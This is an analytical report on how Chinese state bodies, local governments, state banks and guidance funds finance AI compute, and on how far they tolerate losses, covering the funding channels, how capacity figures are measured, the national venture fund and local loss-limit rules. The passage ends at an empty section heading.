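# Chinese State and Local-Government Financing of AI Compute and Its Tolerance of Losses

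## Who pays for AI compute in China, and what it means to tolerate a loss

AI compute means the chips, servers and data centers used to train and run artificial intelligence models. In China, private technology companies pay for a large part of it. Much of the remaining money comes from the state, through central ministries, provinces and cities, state-owned banks and telecom companies, and investment funds that mix public money with other capital. State support goes back at least to 2020, when the central planning agency added AI computing centers, which are data centers filled mainly with AI chips, to its list of "new infrastructure."

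All of these payers can lose money, but the consequences differ. Overbuilding lowers a technology company's reported profit, while a city that overbuilds may still owe a bank for chips that nobody rents.

### The payers

Four central bodies set policy on AI compute and its financing. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, decides which regions host national computing hubs and steers central investment money toward the projects it approves. The Ministry of Finance controls the budget, issues treasury bonds and is the largest shareholder in the Big Fund, the central state's semiconductor investment fund. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, or industry ministry, oversees telecoms and electronics and publishes the best-known count of computing capacity. Its plan through 2030 puts investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan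 ($566 billion), according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), though this does not commit the ministry to paying for it. The National Data Administration, a younger agency under the NDRC, works on linking computing centers so that they can share workloads.

Provinces and cities also set their own targets and spend their own money. In June 2026 the government of Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, set a 2027 target equal to about a twentieth of all the AI compute China had at the time. The municipal government's plan for becoming a computing hub, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), also supports companies that build a linked base in Xinjiang, far to the northwest. Jiujiang, a smaller city on the Yangtze, uses a guidance fund, a government-sponsored investment fund that backs favored industries. Zhang and Xu (2026) put the fund at 2 billion yuan, of which the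 city had paid out 1.085 billion, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. Jiujiang also subsidizes companies' compute and electricity. In Beijing, city and district governments issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a firm's bill for rented computing power (Beijing municipal government, *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent*, 2026).

Cities often build through a local government financing vehicle, a company the city owns that borrows and builds on its behalf. On paper, the debt belongs to the company. State banks are the usual lenders, and they also put capital into the third phase of the Big Fund.

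The state controls the three carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, but they also have shareholders and a steady income from phone and broadband customers, which a city's computing company lacks. China Mobile runs clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips in Hohhot and Harbin, and China Telecom has chosen Inner Mongolia and Guizhou for two large public computing centers. Both details come from *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of AI computing centers by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. China Mobile's general manager, Chen Yangfan, said in September 2026 that the company would step up strategic investment in AI and chip companies.

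Private firms also pay for AI compute, above all Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ByteDance raised its planned 2026 spending on AI infrastructure to about 200 billion yuan (roughly $30 billion), according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). That is a hundred times the size of Jiujiang's fund. ByteDance's most visible project, however, is in Brazil. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had together invested more than 200 billion yuan in Inner Mongolia alone by mid-2026.

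By the end of 2025, the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Such totals need some care, because a good deal of the money is probably for later phases. One campus there belongs to the data center company VNET, and ByteDance possibly uses it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware partly from satellite images, estimates in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) that the campus's capital cost was about $8.4 billion by October 2026 and could reach $26.5 billion in the third quarter of 2027.

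### Four channels for state money

State money reaches AI compute by four main routes.

| Channel | Who puts money in | What the money buys | How it should come back | Where a loss lands first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI firms | Guidance funds, state companies | Stakes in model developers and other AI companies | A stock-market listing or a sale of the shares | The fund's public and private partners |
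| Shares in chip makers | The Big Fund, local funds | Stakes in firms that design or make chips and chipmaking equipment | Dividends or a sale of the shares | The fund's shareholders, including the finance ministry and state banks |
| Local data centers | Cities, their financing vehicles, state banks, bond buyers | Buildings, power supply, servers and chips | Rent from users | The financing vehicle, then its lenders and the city |
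| The national network | The carriers, the central budget, local governments | Hubs, fiber links and platforms that dispatch computing work | Fees from users | The carriers and the public budgets behind the project |

In the first two routes, a fund buys shares. If they become worthless, the fund loses money but owes no payments on them. Local data centers are financed largely with debt, and the interest is due whether or not anyone rents the chips. A bad investment of 100 million yuan can therefore go almost unnoticed in a fund's portfolio but cause a cash crisis in a city's financing vehicle.

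The national network grew out of Eastern Data, Western Compute, a 2022 program that steers data centers toward eight hubs, several of which are in the interior, where power is cheap. By March 2026, those hubs held more than 80 percent of China's AI compute, according to CGTN (2026). In April 2026, the leadership listed the computing network as one of six basic networks, along with water, electricity and logistics.

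The table includes private firms only as companies whose shares a fund might buy, but they are also customers in the two data center channels. When a city's computing center rents chips to an AI company, the rent is supposed to repay the loan. If the company uses a compute voucher, one public budget supplies part of the income that another public body needs to service its debt.

### What the capacity figures measure

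Developers use compute for training, which builds a model in long runs on large clusters of linked chips, and for inference, which runs the finished model each time a user asks it something. According to CAICT, training a large general model from scratch, with 100 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), requires a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips. A center perhaps a tenth as powerful can handle inference, or fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular industry. Training needs raw speed and fast links between chips, while inference depends more on memory and how quickly data moves in and out of it.

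The research firm IDC expects inference to make up more than 70 percent of Chinese demand for AI compute by 2027, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry newsletter from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. Small local centers that can't handle the most capable models could therefore still attract inference customers, provided that their chips and software suit those customers and their prices are acceptable.

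Officials measure capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. These figures assume that chips run at their rated speed, which is higher for 16-bit numbers (FP16) than for 32-bit numbers (FP32). *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) points out that an earlier national target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025 used FP32, so it can't be compared directly with today's FP16 totals.

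China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute at FP16 at the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to industry ministry figures reported by Xinhua (2026). Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave a figure about a tenth higher for the same date, 2,400 EFLOPS (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

The 71.4 percent rate that the ministry announced alongside its total is easy to misread. It is the 上架率, the share of rack space that has equipment in it, and it covers all the country's computing facilities, including ordinary data centers with few AI chips. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls it the "overall utilization rate" in English, while CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) uses a closer translation, "rack utilization rate."

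People use "utilization" to mean at least three things: the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of chips that customers rent, and the share of the chips' computing capacity that does useful work. For training, engineers measure the third as model FLOPS utilization, which is the number of calculations a training run performs divided by the number the chips could theoretically perform. CAICT found that 40 to 50 percent counts as good. Suppose a center fills 90 percent of its racks, rents out half of the chips, and its customers reach 40 percent model FLOPS utilization. Its manager could truthfully report utilization of 90, 50 or 40 percent, while the center delivers 18 percent of the calculations that full racks could theoretically perform.

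Even busy chips may be of little use for a frontier model, because much of the capacity is spread across separate sites. At the end of 2025, Jiangsu province had 65.51 EFLOPS of AI compute and 284 working data centers of all kinds, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Nationwide, 52 facilities had more than 10,000 AI chips each by mid-2026. The VNET campus in Ulanqab, which is large by Chinese standards, holds the equivalent of about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Prometheus site in the United States had reached the equivalent of about 760,000 by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. The carriers are working on ways to train one model across several sites. In a China Unicom test over 300 kilometers of fiber, CAICT reports, the linked sites kept more than 95 percent of the efficiency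 of a single cluster. This result is promising, but linking sites over one connection is much simpler than pooling hundreds of centers with different chips.

The chips are the other difficulty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China by rated speed, though rated speed may not reflect real performance. The software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips where they can get them.

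The official total looks plausible as a count of hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate, adds up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production and arrives at roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country. Hu's figures imply about 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, or some 1.6 million H100s at a rated speed of about one PFLOPS each at FP16. The two estimates are close, given their wide error bars. ChinaTalk also counts about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use remotely in data centers abroad, over a third of its total of 2.8 million. The official figure excludes this overseas compute, most of which is also outside the four channels of state finance.

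### Four ways to tolerate a loss

Writers on Chinese industrial policy often say the state has a high tolerance for losses. The phrase can refer to four different kinds of behavior, and a government may show one without the others.

A state investor may accept a low expected return from the start. If private investors require 8 percent a year and a city fund accepts 2 percent, the private investors expect 100 yuan to grow to about 216 yuan over ten years, while the city expects about 122. The difference is in effect a subsidy, but a project that earns 2 percent has still met the city's target.

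A patient investor waits longer for a return. An investment that doubles in seven years earns about 10 percent a year, and one that doubles in fourteen years earns about 5 percent. A fund with a long life can hold shares in a chip maker through lean years that would force a private fund to sell, but it still expects its money back.

Under a fault-tolerance rule, auditors and superiors do not blame a fund manager for a failed investment as long as the manager followed procedure and the losses stay within set limits. Such a rule may make officials more willing to take risks, but it does not recover the lost public money or guarantee the failed company more funding.

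Refinancing a failed project means putting in more money. A city lends again to a center that cannot pay its bills, or a bank rolls over a loan that it knows the borrower cannot service. This can look like patience from outside, and the best test is probably when the investor agreed to wait. A bank that signs a fifteen-year loan at the outset is being patient, but one that extends a five-year loan to fifteen because the borrower has run out of cash is rescuing the borrower.

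The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint, beginning in 1976, to describe this last kind of behavior. An organization has a hard budget constraint if it must live within its income or close. The constraint is soft if the organization expects someone else, usually the state, to cover its losses. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) objected to readers who applied the idea only to loss-making socialist firms, and traced it through many kinds of organization, including under capitalism. He also wrote that a single bailout does not create the syndrome, which develops when everyone comes to expect rescue. Casual users of the term tend to leave out this condition.

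The expectation that a city will keep funding a failing project does harm before any loss occurs. Suppose a city's financing vehicle spends 1 billion yuan on a computing center and finds few customers. For another 200 million, it could replace the software and some of the chips and collect 500 million in rent over the center's life. If it stops, it collects nothing. The first billion is gone either way, so spending the 200 million is sensible. But the whole project then costs 1.2 billion and brings in 500 million, and no one who foresaw this would have started it. A builder who knows the city will reason this way has little reason to check for customers first. Economists call this a time inconsistency problem, because the threat to let a bad project fail stops being credible once the money has been spent.

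Scholars disagree about why states behave this way. Kornai emphasized paternalism, the unwillingness of higher bodies to let the enterprises under them fail, whereas *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that other causes are stronger.

The soft budget constraint therefore describes only the fourth kind of tolerance, and only where borrowers have come to expect it. A government that accepts a 2 percent return can still close a center that earns nothing. But the other kinds of tolerance can lead to the fourth. Officials who face no blame for a failure may find it easier to approve a second loan, and a very patient fund may be slow to admit that a company can't be saved.

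The distinction matters because returns on AI in China are low so far. The country's six leading AI firms have about 10 percent as much AI revenue as the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some local computing centers are reportedly already idle. If AI firms' returns stay this low, which of these payers could keep paying, and for what?

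## Government guidance funds: how public money becomes shares in AI firms

Chinese governments have bought stakes in thousands of AI companies through guidance funds. The NDRC introduced these funds in a 2005 decree, and they spread as officials came to see the waste and corruption in ordinary subsidies. The reasoning was that professional managers with their own money at stake would choose companies better than officials could. The credit-rating agency Lianhe Ratings counted 2,023 industrial and venture guidance funds by 2024, to which investors had subscribed, or promised, 6.44 trillion yuan. It is harder to determine how much of that money has reached companies.

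### From a target to a shareholding

A sponsor, usually a city or a province, starts a fund by announcing how much it wants to raise. Most sponsors aim to supply 20 to 30 percent from their own budgets and find the rest elsewhere, according to Luong, Arnold and Murphy's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021). Officials call the outside money "social capital." The investors typically form a limited partnership. The limited partners put in money and share the gains and losses, while a general partner picks the investments and runs the fund day to day. The general partner may be an independent firm, a state investment company or a body that the sponsoring agency created for the purpose.

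Guidance funds sometimes buy shares in companies directly or pay for physical projects such as industrial parks, but more often they put money into other funds, called sub-funds, which then choose the companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced the money of 1,863 government funds and found that 73 percent went through such intermediaries. In January 2026, Shanghai's three leading industry funds of funds chose 17 sub-funds, six of them for AI, after 53 organizations applied. They planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan, about 21 percent of the sub-funds' combined 22.89 billion, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Shanghai also has a 10-billion-yuan fund for future industries that consists entirely of government money, according to China Daily's *Shanghai fund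 to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025).

Layering funds can make a small public contribution look very large. Suppose a city puts 2.5 billion yuan into a 10-billion-yuan fund, which provides a fifth of the money in sub-funds totalling 50 billion. The city can announce that its money "leveraged" twenty times as much. Adding the fund to its sub-funds gives 60 billion yuan, but the actual total is 50 billion because the sum counts the fund's 10 billion twice.

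Suppose one of the sub-funds pays 100 million yuan for 10% of an AI company that later lists at a value of 5 billion yuan. Ignoring fees and later share issues, the stake is now worth 500 million yuan. The city owns a quarter of a fifth of that stake, or 5%, so its 5 million yuan of public money has become 25 million. If the company fails, the city loses the 5 million. Some sponsors take on more than their share of the risk by giving up returns or agreeing to cover other investors' losses.

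A fund gets most of its money back when it sells its shares, and the wait is getting longer. The median time to an exit (a listing or a sale) for Chinese AI companies rose from five or six years in the late 2010s to nearly ten in 2025, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), an analysis for the data company PitchBook. Some relief came in January 2026, when the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong within eight days of each other and raised $2.4 billion. But a listing mainly raises cash for the company, and early investors still have to sell their own shares to get their money back.

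### Why "social capital" is often state money

In these funds, "social capital" means all money from outside the sponsor's own contribution, and state-owned companies and state banks supply much of it. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) reports that China's national auditor examined 235 funds in 16 provinces in 2016 and found that private capital made up only 15 percent of the money they had raised. If the sponsor of such a fund puts in 25 of every 100 yuan and private investors put in 15, other parts of the state supply the remaining 60. The sponsor is then a minority investor, but the state as a whole bears 85 percent of any loss.

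A regional fund for Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, founded in December 2025, is a recent example. Its first manager was CICC Capital, part of the group of China's sovereign wealth fund, China Investment Corporation. In February 2026, a new company took over as managing partner. CICC Capital owns 51 percent of that company, another firm under the sovereign wealth fund 28 percent, New China Life Insurance 11 percent, and two investors tied to the Beijing government 5 percent each, according to 环球网 (2026). Insurers from the same group also invested in the fund. One of them, Zhonghui Life, said investments like this showed the strategic leading role of state capital.

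Local rules are meant to separate government contributions from state companies' own investments. Under Chongqing's fund regulations of February 2026, money that the city gives a state company specifically for a fund should in principle count as a government contribution. But because cash is interchangeable, a city could strengthen a state company's finances in general, and the company could then invest in the fund on its own account.

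Private investors have reasons to stay out of guidance funds. Local governments usually want a fund to invest in their own area or in industries they favor, and they expect two or three yuan of private money for each yuan they put in. An executive at a leading venture capital firm told Wei and colleagues that the best firms can raise money in the market and have little need for government money. Less successful firms are more eager to take part, but they are worse at finding other investors.

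Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, see the heavy state presence as a strength. In their account, guidance funds let the state turn its companies' assets, as well as its tax revenue, into venture capital. China Tobacco, for example, was an early investor in the Big Fund. This is an advantage when private money is scarce. It does less to bring market discipline into industrial policy, which was the original aim, because the investors who are supposed to impose that discipline answer to the same state.

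Some local governments now borrow their own share too, using special-purpose bonds, which are supposed to be repaid from the income of the projects they fund. These bonds used to pay only for infrastructure and, from 2024, for replacing hidden debt. In late 2024, the State Council opened them to any project outside a list of prohibited uses, and in June 2025 Beijing became the first local government to put the proceeds into a guidance fund. By August, Jiangsu province had announced 9 billion yuan in these bonds and the city of Guangzhou had disclosed plans to put in 2 billion, according to Trivium China's *More localities issue debt to fund venture investments* (2025).

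This weakens one of the main attractions of buying shares, because a city that borrowed its contribution owes interest whatever the shares are worth. At an illustrative interest rate of 2 percent, Guangzhou would pay 40 million yuan a year on its 2 billion from the start, while a typical AI investment might return nothing for a decade. If the bond came due before the fund had sold its shares, the city would have to repay the full 2 billion from other sources. Guangzhou could therefore run short of cash even if the fund eventually made a profit.

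### The national fund and its tenfold target

The largest new fund is the central government's national venture capital guidance fund. The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance launched it on December 26, 2025, with 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) of central money and a target of 1 trillion yuan, according to *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025). A national company invests in three regional funds, which cover Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta and the area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. The regional funds invest in sub-funds and directly in some companies. They began with 49 sub-funds and 27 projects.

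China's national venture capital guidance fund will last 20 years, ten for investing and ten for selling. The government agreed to this wait at the outset, so it counts as patience rather than a rescue. At least 70 percent of the money should go to seed-stage and early-stage companies, and the managers do not have to invest in any particular place, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). The finance ministry plans to judge the fund by its policy results and its compliance with the rules, not by short-term losses on single projects. AI is one of the fund's listed sectors, along with quantum technology, biomedicine, aerospace and several others.

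To reach the target, other investors must supply nine yuan for every yuan of central money, mostly at the lowest tier, the sub-funds. Each regional fund is worth a little over 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). Together they hold about 150 billion, so if all the central money passes through them, other investors add only about half a yuan per central yuan at the regional tier. For the sub-funds to reach 1 trillion yuan, outside investors would then have to supply the other 850 billion, and the regional funds could supply only 15 percent of the average sub-fund.

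That total would be hard to reach by current standards. 150 billion yuan would support sub-funds worth about 730 billion at the 21 percent share in Shanghai's January round, or 500 billion at a 30 percent share. The regional funds could raise more money themselves, and officials expect to set up more than 600 sub-funds, which would need to average about 1.7 billion yuan each to reach it.

The size of China's venture market suggests that the national fund may have as much trouble finding good companies as finding investors. To spend 1 trillion yuan over ten years, the fund and its partners would have to invest 100 billion yuan a year. That is more than a quarter of all venture investment in China in 2025, which PitchBook's figures imply was about $54 billion, or 375 billion yuan. If the 70 percent rule applied to the full trillion, 70 billion yuan a year would have to go to young companies.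 Early-stage AI deals from all investors totaled about 23 billion yuan in 2025, though AI is only one of the fund's sectors.

The headline target can probably be met if local governments and state companies make up the shortfall, as they have done before. Whether their money adds to companies' funding depends on what they would otherwise have done with it. If a province moves 5 billion yuan from its own guidance fund into a national sub-fund, the national total grows by 5 billion and companies receive nothing extra.

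### The January 2026 framework

Local funds tend to invest in the same industries. A private equity executive told Wei and colleagues that almost every province had a fund for medicine and biotechnology, although only a few cities had much of an industry to invest in. In January 2025, the General Office of the State Council issued guidelines on a related problem, local governments' use of investment funds to poach companies and talent from their neighbors.

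A year later, the NDRC and three ministries issued the first national framework on where government funds should invest. *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026) describes its 14 measures. National funds should focus on core technologies and gaps in China's industrial system. Local funds should upgrade existing industries and help small private technology companies, in line with local strengths. The framework bars funds from adding to hidden local-government debt, though special-purpose bonds, which are official debt, presumably remain allowed. Besides duplication, its opening articles identify the risk that government money may crowd out private investors who would have invested anyway.

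The NDRC published evaluation rules on the same day. A fund's results will affect its budget, its survival and the assessment of its managers. But the rules may encourage the herding that the framework is meant to stop. The scoring system has 13 indicators and gives policy fit a weight of 60 percent, and its list of favored future industries includes generative AI and humanoid robots. A manager in a city with no robot makers has to weigh the points available for backing robots against the instruction to respect local conditions. The effect will depend largely on how strictly evaluators apply that instruction.

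### How much the funds have raised and spent

Published totals for guidance funds differ by trillions of yuan, mostly because some count targets and others count commitments.

| Source | Date of count | Number of funds | Target (trillion yuan) | Raised or committed (trillion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11 | 4.76 |
| Wei and colleagues | End of 2021 | 1,849 | 10.18 | Not given |
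| Beraja and colleagues | Mid-2023 | 1,863 | Not given | About 6.5 ($912 billion) |
| Lianhe Ratings | 2024 | 2,023 | Not given | 6.44 |

By early 2020, guidance funds had raised about 43 percent of the amount they had announced. Wei and colleagues looked at the shortfall fund by fund, using data from the research firm Zero2IPO and interviews with five people in Beijing. By the end of 2021, only 26 percent of the funds had reached their targets, while more than 61 percent were still raising money. Funds in the east and center did better than those in the west and northeast.

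They found that only 633 funds, or 34 percent, had made even one investment. The true share is probably higher, because Zero2IPO relies largely on public disclosures and investors' reports, and Beraja and colleagues warn that such data may favor prominent deals. Beraja and colleagues checked their own data against company registration records, which show shareholders whether or not anyone announced a deal. Even a large correction would still leave many funds with few or no investments.

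Politics explains part of the gap. An ambitious target helps a local leader get noticed, but leaders move on after a few years, and their successors prefer to start their own funds. In 2016, Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, helped set up a big data fund that was supposed to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. The provincial leader behind the big data strategy left for Chongqing in July 2017, and Wei and colleagues found no investment by the fund as of 2021. Guizhou got its data centers anyway, because Apple, Tencent and Huawei came for cheap power, a mild climate and other official support, but it lacked a supply of local start-ups for a fund to buy into.

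Some governments close funds that fail to perform. In 2021, Shenzhen terminated 19 inactive sub-funds and took back 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. This is the opposite of a soft budget constraint, though cancelling a commitment is easier than writing off money that a company has already spent.

### Which AI companies the funds chose

Beraja and colleagues offer the best evidence on where the money went. Since most of it passes through other funds, they traced shareholdings through up to four levels, until they had linked more than 90 percent of the money to operating companies. They put the total at $912 billion over the decade to mid-2023. Companies may have received less, because the paper describes this sum both as money invested and as the funds' total capital, and the sum is close to Lianhe Ratings' figure for subscriptions.

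Between 2000 and 2023, the funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies, an average of about $19 million each. AI made up 23 percent of their investments by value, compared with 21 percent for private venture funds. The main difference is that government funds also operate in poorer provinces with hardly any private venture capital, while private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces.

The government funds also picked companies with weaker records. Before investment, privately backed companies had produced about three more major AI software products than similar companies without venture funding, while government-backed companies had produced about one more. After investment, software output grew faster at the government-backed companies. By the end of 2023, it had risen by around 500 percent relative to companies without funding, compared with about 380 percent for privately backed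 companies.

The growth rates somewhat overstate the government funds' performance, because their companies started from a lower base. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from three to fourteen grows by only 367 percent but ends with far more products. The privately backed companies finished with more software in total. Software counts also don't measure revenue, or show whether a fund could sell its shares at a profit. The results are evidence against the view that officials simply waste the money or hand it to friends, but Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed to judge whether the gains were worth $184 billion.

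The government invested first in about 71 percent of the study's 4,115 AI companies that had both government and private investors. Beraja and colleagues think that private investors treat the government's choice as a signal that a company suits official policy. As evidence, they show that private investment was more likely to follow when a government fund had itself picked the company. Private investors were 21 percentage points more likely to follow a direct investment by a fund from the company's hometown than an indirect investment by a fund from elsewhere.

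The signal theory is plausible, but the 71 percent figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Government funds may invest earlier, in which case private investors would usually come second even if they ignored the government. The figure also excludes the 5,508 AI companies with government money, 57 percent of the total, that had no private venture investor on record. And if private investors are attracted by the funds' direct choices of companies, the funds make little use of this, since about four-fifths of their AI transactions go through intermediaries.

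### How fund managers see government investors

State money may end up in weaker companies partly because the best fund managers would rather not take it. Colonnelli, Li and Liu tested this in a 2019 field experiment, reported in *Investing with the Government* (2023). With Zero2IPO, they asked 688 venture capital and private equity fund managers to each rate 20 invented investor profiles from 1 to 10. The investors' size, location, government ties and other features varied at random. The managers knew the profiles were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

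Government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.11 points on average, a small effect given the average rating of 6.4. Still, Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid an investor with government ties. This figure is only a rough guide because they derived it by comparing the effect with the managers' preference for larger investors.

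The effect also varied widely among managers and investors. Private managers rated government investors 0.17 points lower, and the best performers among them disliked government investors most. Managers with some state ownership didn't mind them. Ties to the central government lowered an investor's rating by 0.33 points and ties to a provincial government by 0.11, while ties to a local government made no clear difference. Local officials can help a company with permits and taxes, which probably makes up for the trouble they cause. In a follow-up survey of 361 managers in 2021, the most common complaint about government investors was interference in investment decisions.

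This is awkward for the national fund, because its money comes from the level of government that managers liked least. Its designers seem to have understood the complaint, since they left investment decisions to professional managers and dropped the usual requirement to invest locally. It will take some years to see whether officials keep to these terms.

The managers' preferences may also matter less than they did in 2019. Private and foreign investors have since pulled back, and guidance funds have become the largest investors in Chinese venture capital funds, according to Trivium China. A manager who could once turn down state money may now have few other offers. The experiment also did not cover the founders of AI companies, who might care less about where a fund's money comes from.

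### How much of the money reaches compute

Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to Tng and George. PitchBook recorded 1,013 AI deals in 2025, so these investors took part in about one in seven. The count probably misses a lot of state money. Beraja and colleagues found more than 20,000 government transactions with AI companies up to 2023 by following the money through intermediate funds and using a broad definition of AI that included robotics, automation and big data.

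Investors of all kinds put $10.5 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025, according to PitchBook, including $4.2 billion into software, $2.7 billion into computer hardware and $1.6 billion into AI chips. Hardware and chips together received about 41 percent of the total. That percentage is probably higher for government-linked investors, who favor both sectors, especially chips.

Only part of this relates to data centers. The hardware category includes servers and AI accelerators but also devices that run AI outside data centers. "AI company" is also a loose label. The two largest deals on PitchBook's list since 2023 went to Rokid, which makes augmented-reality devices, and Avatr, which makes electric cars. The share for robots is harder to determine because studies and official lists tend to count robots as part of AI or alongside it.

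When a fund buys shares in a chip designer, the money pays for engineers, prototypes and production, but someone still has to buy the chips before they go into a data center. Investing in a model developer supports compute more directly, because the company will spend some of the money on renting it. A few local funds, such as Jiujiang's, pay for infrastructure themselves.

Guidance funds' investments in AI firms are small compared with the cost of data centers. ByteDance plans to spend nearly three times as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as all investors, public and private, put into Chinese AI companies through venture deals in 2025. Leaving aside the Big Fund, which has much more money for chips, guidance funds can help create companies that make or rent AI chips, but other parts of the state and the large technology firms have to pay for most of the data centers.

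## Rules that permit fund losses, and practices that punish them

Many young technology companies fail, so a government that wants its funds to back them has to decide what happens to the fund manager when they do. China's central government set out its position in January 2025, in guidelines that also dealt with local governments poaching companies from each other. The guidelines are usually called Document No. 1, after their serial number.

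How state funds treat losses matters more now that private investors have withdrawn. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to Chen's *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026). A start-up that state funds consider too risky may now have no other investors to approach.

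### Document No. 1

The main promise to tolerate losses is in Article 16 of the General Office of the State Council's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025). Under that article, assessors should tolerate "normal investment risks" and should not "simply" base their assessments on the profit or loss of one project or one year. The General Office also encouraged fault-tolerance rules for diligent, compliant managers.

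The word "simply" lets an assessor count a failed project against a manager, as long as the assessment also considers other factors. Local governments don't have to adopt a fault-tolerance rule, and the General Office didn't define a normal risk or give a figure for an acceptable loss.

Under Article 15, finance departments evaluate funds mainly on their policy goals and can adjust managers' fees according to the results. A fund that lost money but helped build a local chip industry could therefore score well. Article 6 permits longer evaluation cycles for venture capital funds, and under Article 25 officials should stay out of individual investment decisions. But Article 22 provides for discipline or prosecution of fund staff who neglect their duties. After a company collapses, it can be hard to tell an unlucky investment from a negligent one, and Document No. 1 contains no test for doing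 so.

### Local loss limits

Several local governments have put numbers on the promise.

| Place | What the limit applies to | Permitted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou Development District | One direct seed or angel investment | 100 percent |
| Nanshan district, Shenzhen | One project of a 500-million-yuan fund | 100 percent |
| Guiyang | The city's angel fund as a whole | 50 percent of paid-in capital |
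| Hefei | The city's seed fund as a whole | 60 percent |
| Anhui province | Provincial angel funds of funds | Up to 80 percent |

Seed and angel investments are the earliest stakes investors buy in a company, often before it has a product. The Guangzhou rule took effect in February 2025 and runs for three years, according to Mok's *Guangzhou Development District (Huangpu District), Implementing Rules for Direct Equity Investment* (2025).

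A loss limit of 100 percent on a project is effectively no limit, because a shareholder can't lose more than it paid. This is still a real change. *Bold step to innovation* (Li, 2025) reports that similar funds typically allow a loss of 50 to 70 percent on a project. Even with a 70 percent limit, a fund breaks the rule whenever a start-up it backed goes bankrupt and leaves nothing behind, which is the most ordinary kind of failure.

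The other three limits apply to the whole fund, so a few total losses don't matter if other investments do well enough. Guiyang released its rules around March 2025, and they impressed venture capitalists, according to China Policy's *new national VC fund signals a shift in tech strategy* (2025). Guiyang's draft for public comment, *贵阳市天使投资引导基金管理办法*, gives the fund 15 years to invest and five to sell. The 50 percent allowance applies only if the manager obeyed the rules and worked diligently, and if the losses came from causes outside the manager's control, such as market conditions.

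Local governments look to each other when setting loss limits. Hefei's 2025 rules for its seed fund, *合肥市种子基金管理办法*, raised the limit from 50 to 60 percent, which officials justified by pointing to funds elsewhere that allowed up to 80. The rules also extended the normal holding period from six years to eight. Losses above the limit come first out of a reserve built from earlier profits, then out of the manager's bonuses, and from nothing else. Anhui, Hefei's province, moved to 80 percent for its angel funds of funds in January 2026, according to the newswire GMT8 Press.

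These are mostly small investments. Hefei's seed fund can put at most 4 million yuan into one company, and Guiyang's draft would allow up to 20 million. That may be enough to start a software company or a small chip designer, but it buys few AI servers. The company that manages Nanshan's fund has invested in Lanxin Computing, which designs high-performance chips. Lanxin's head of financing, Cui Wenxue, told Li that breakthroughs in high-end chips take about five to ten years.

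Policy has instead become stricter on projects that the government pays for itself. In April 2026, the General Office of the State Council's *Deepening the Reform of the Investment Approval System* (2026) introduced lifelong responsibility for decisions on these projects. This presumably covers a data center that a city pays for from its budget, but not a fund's purchase of shares. Officials therefore have the most freedom to lose money on the smallest investments.

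### An illustrative fund

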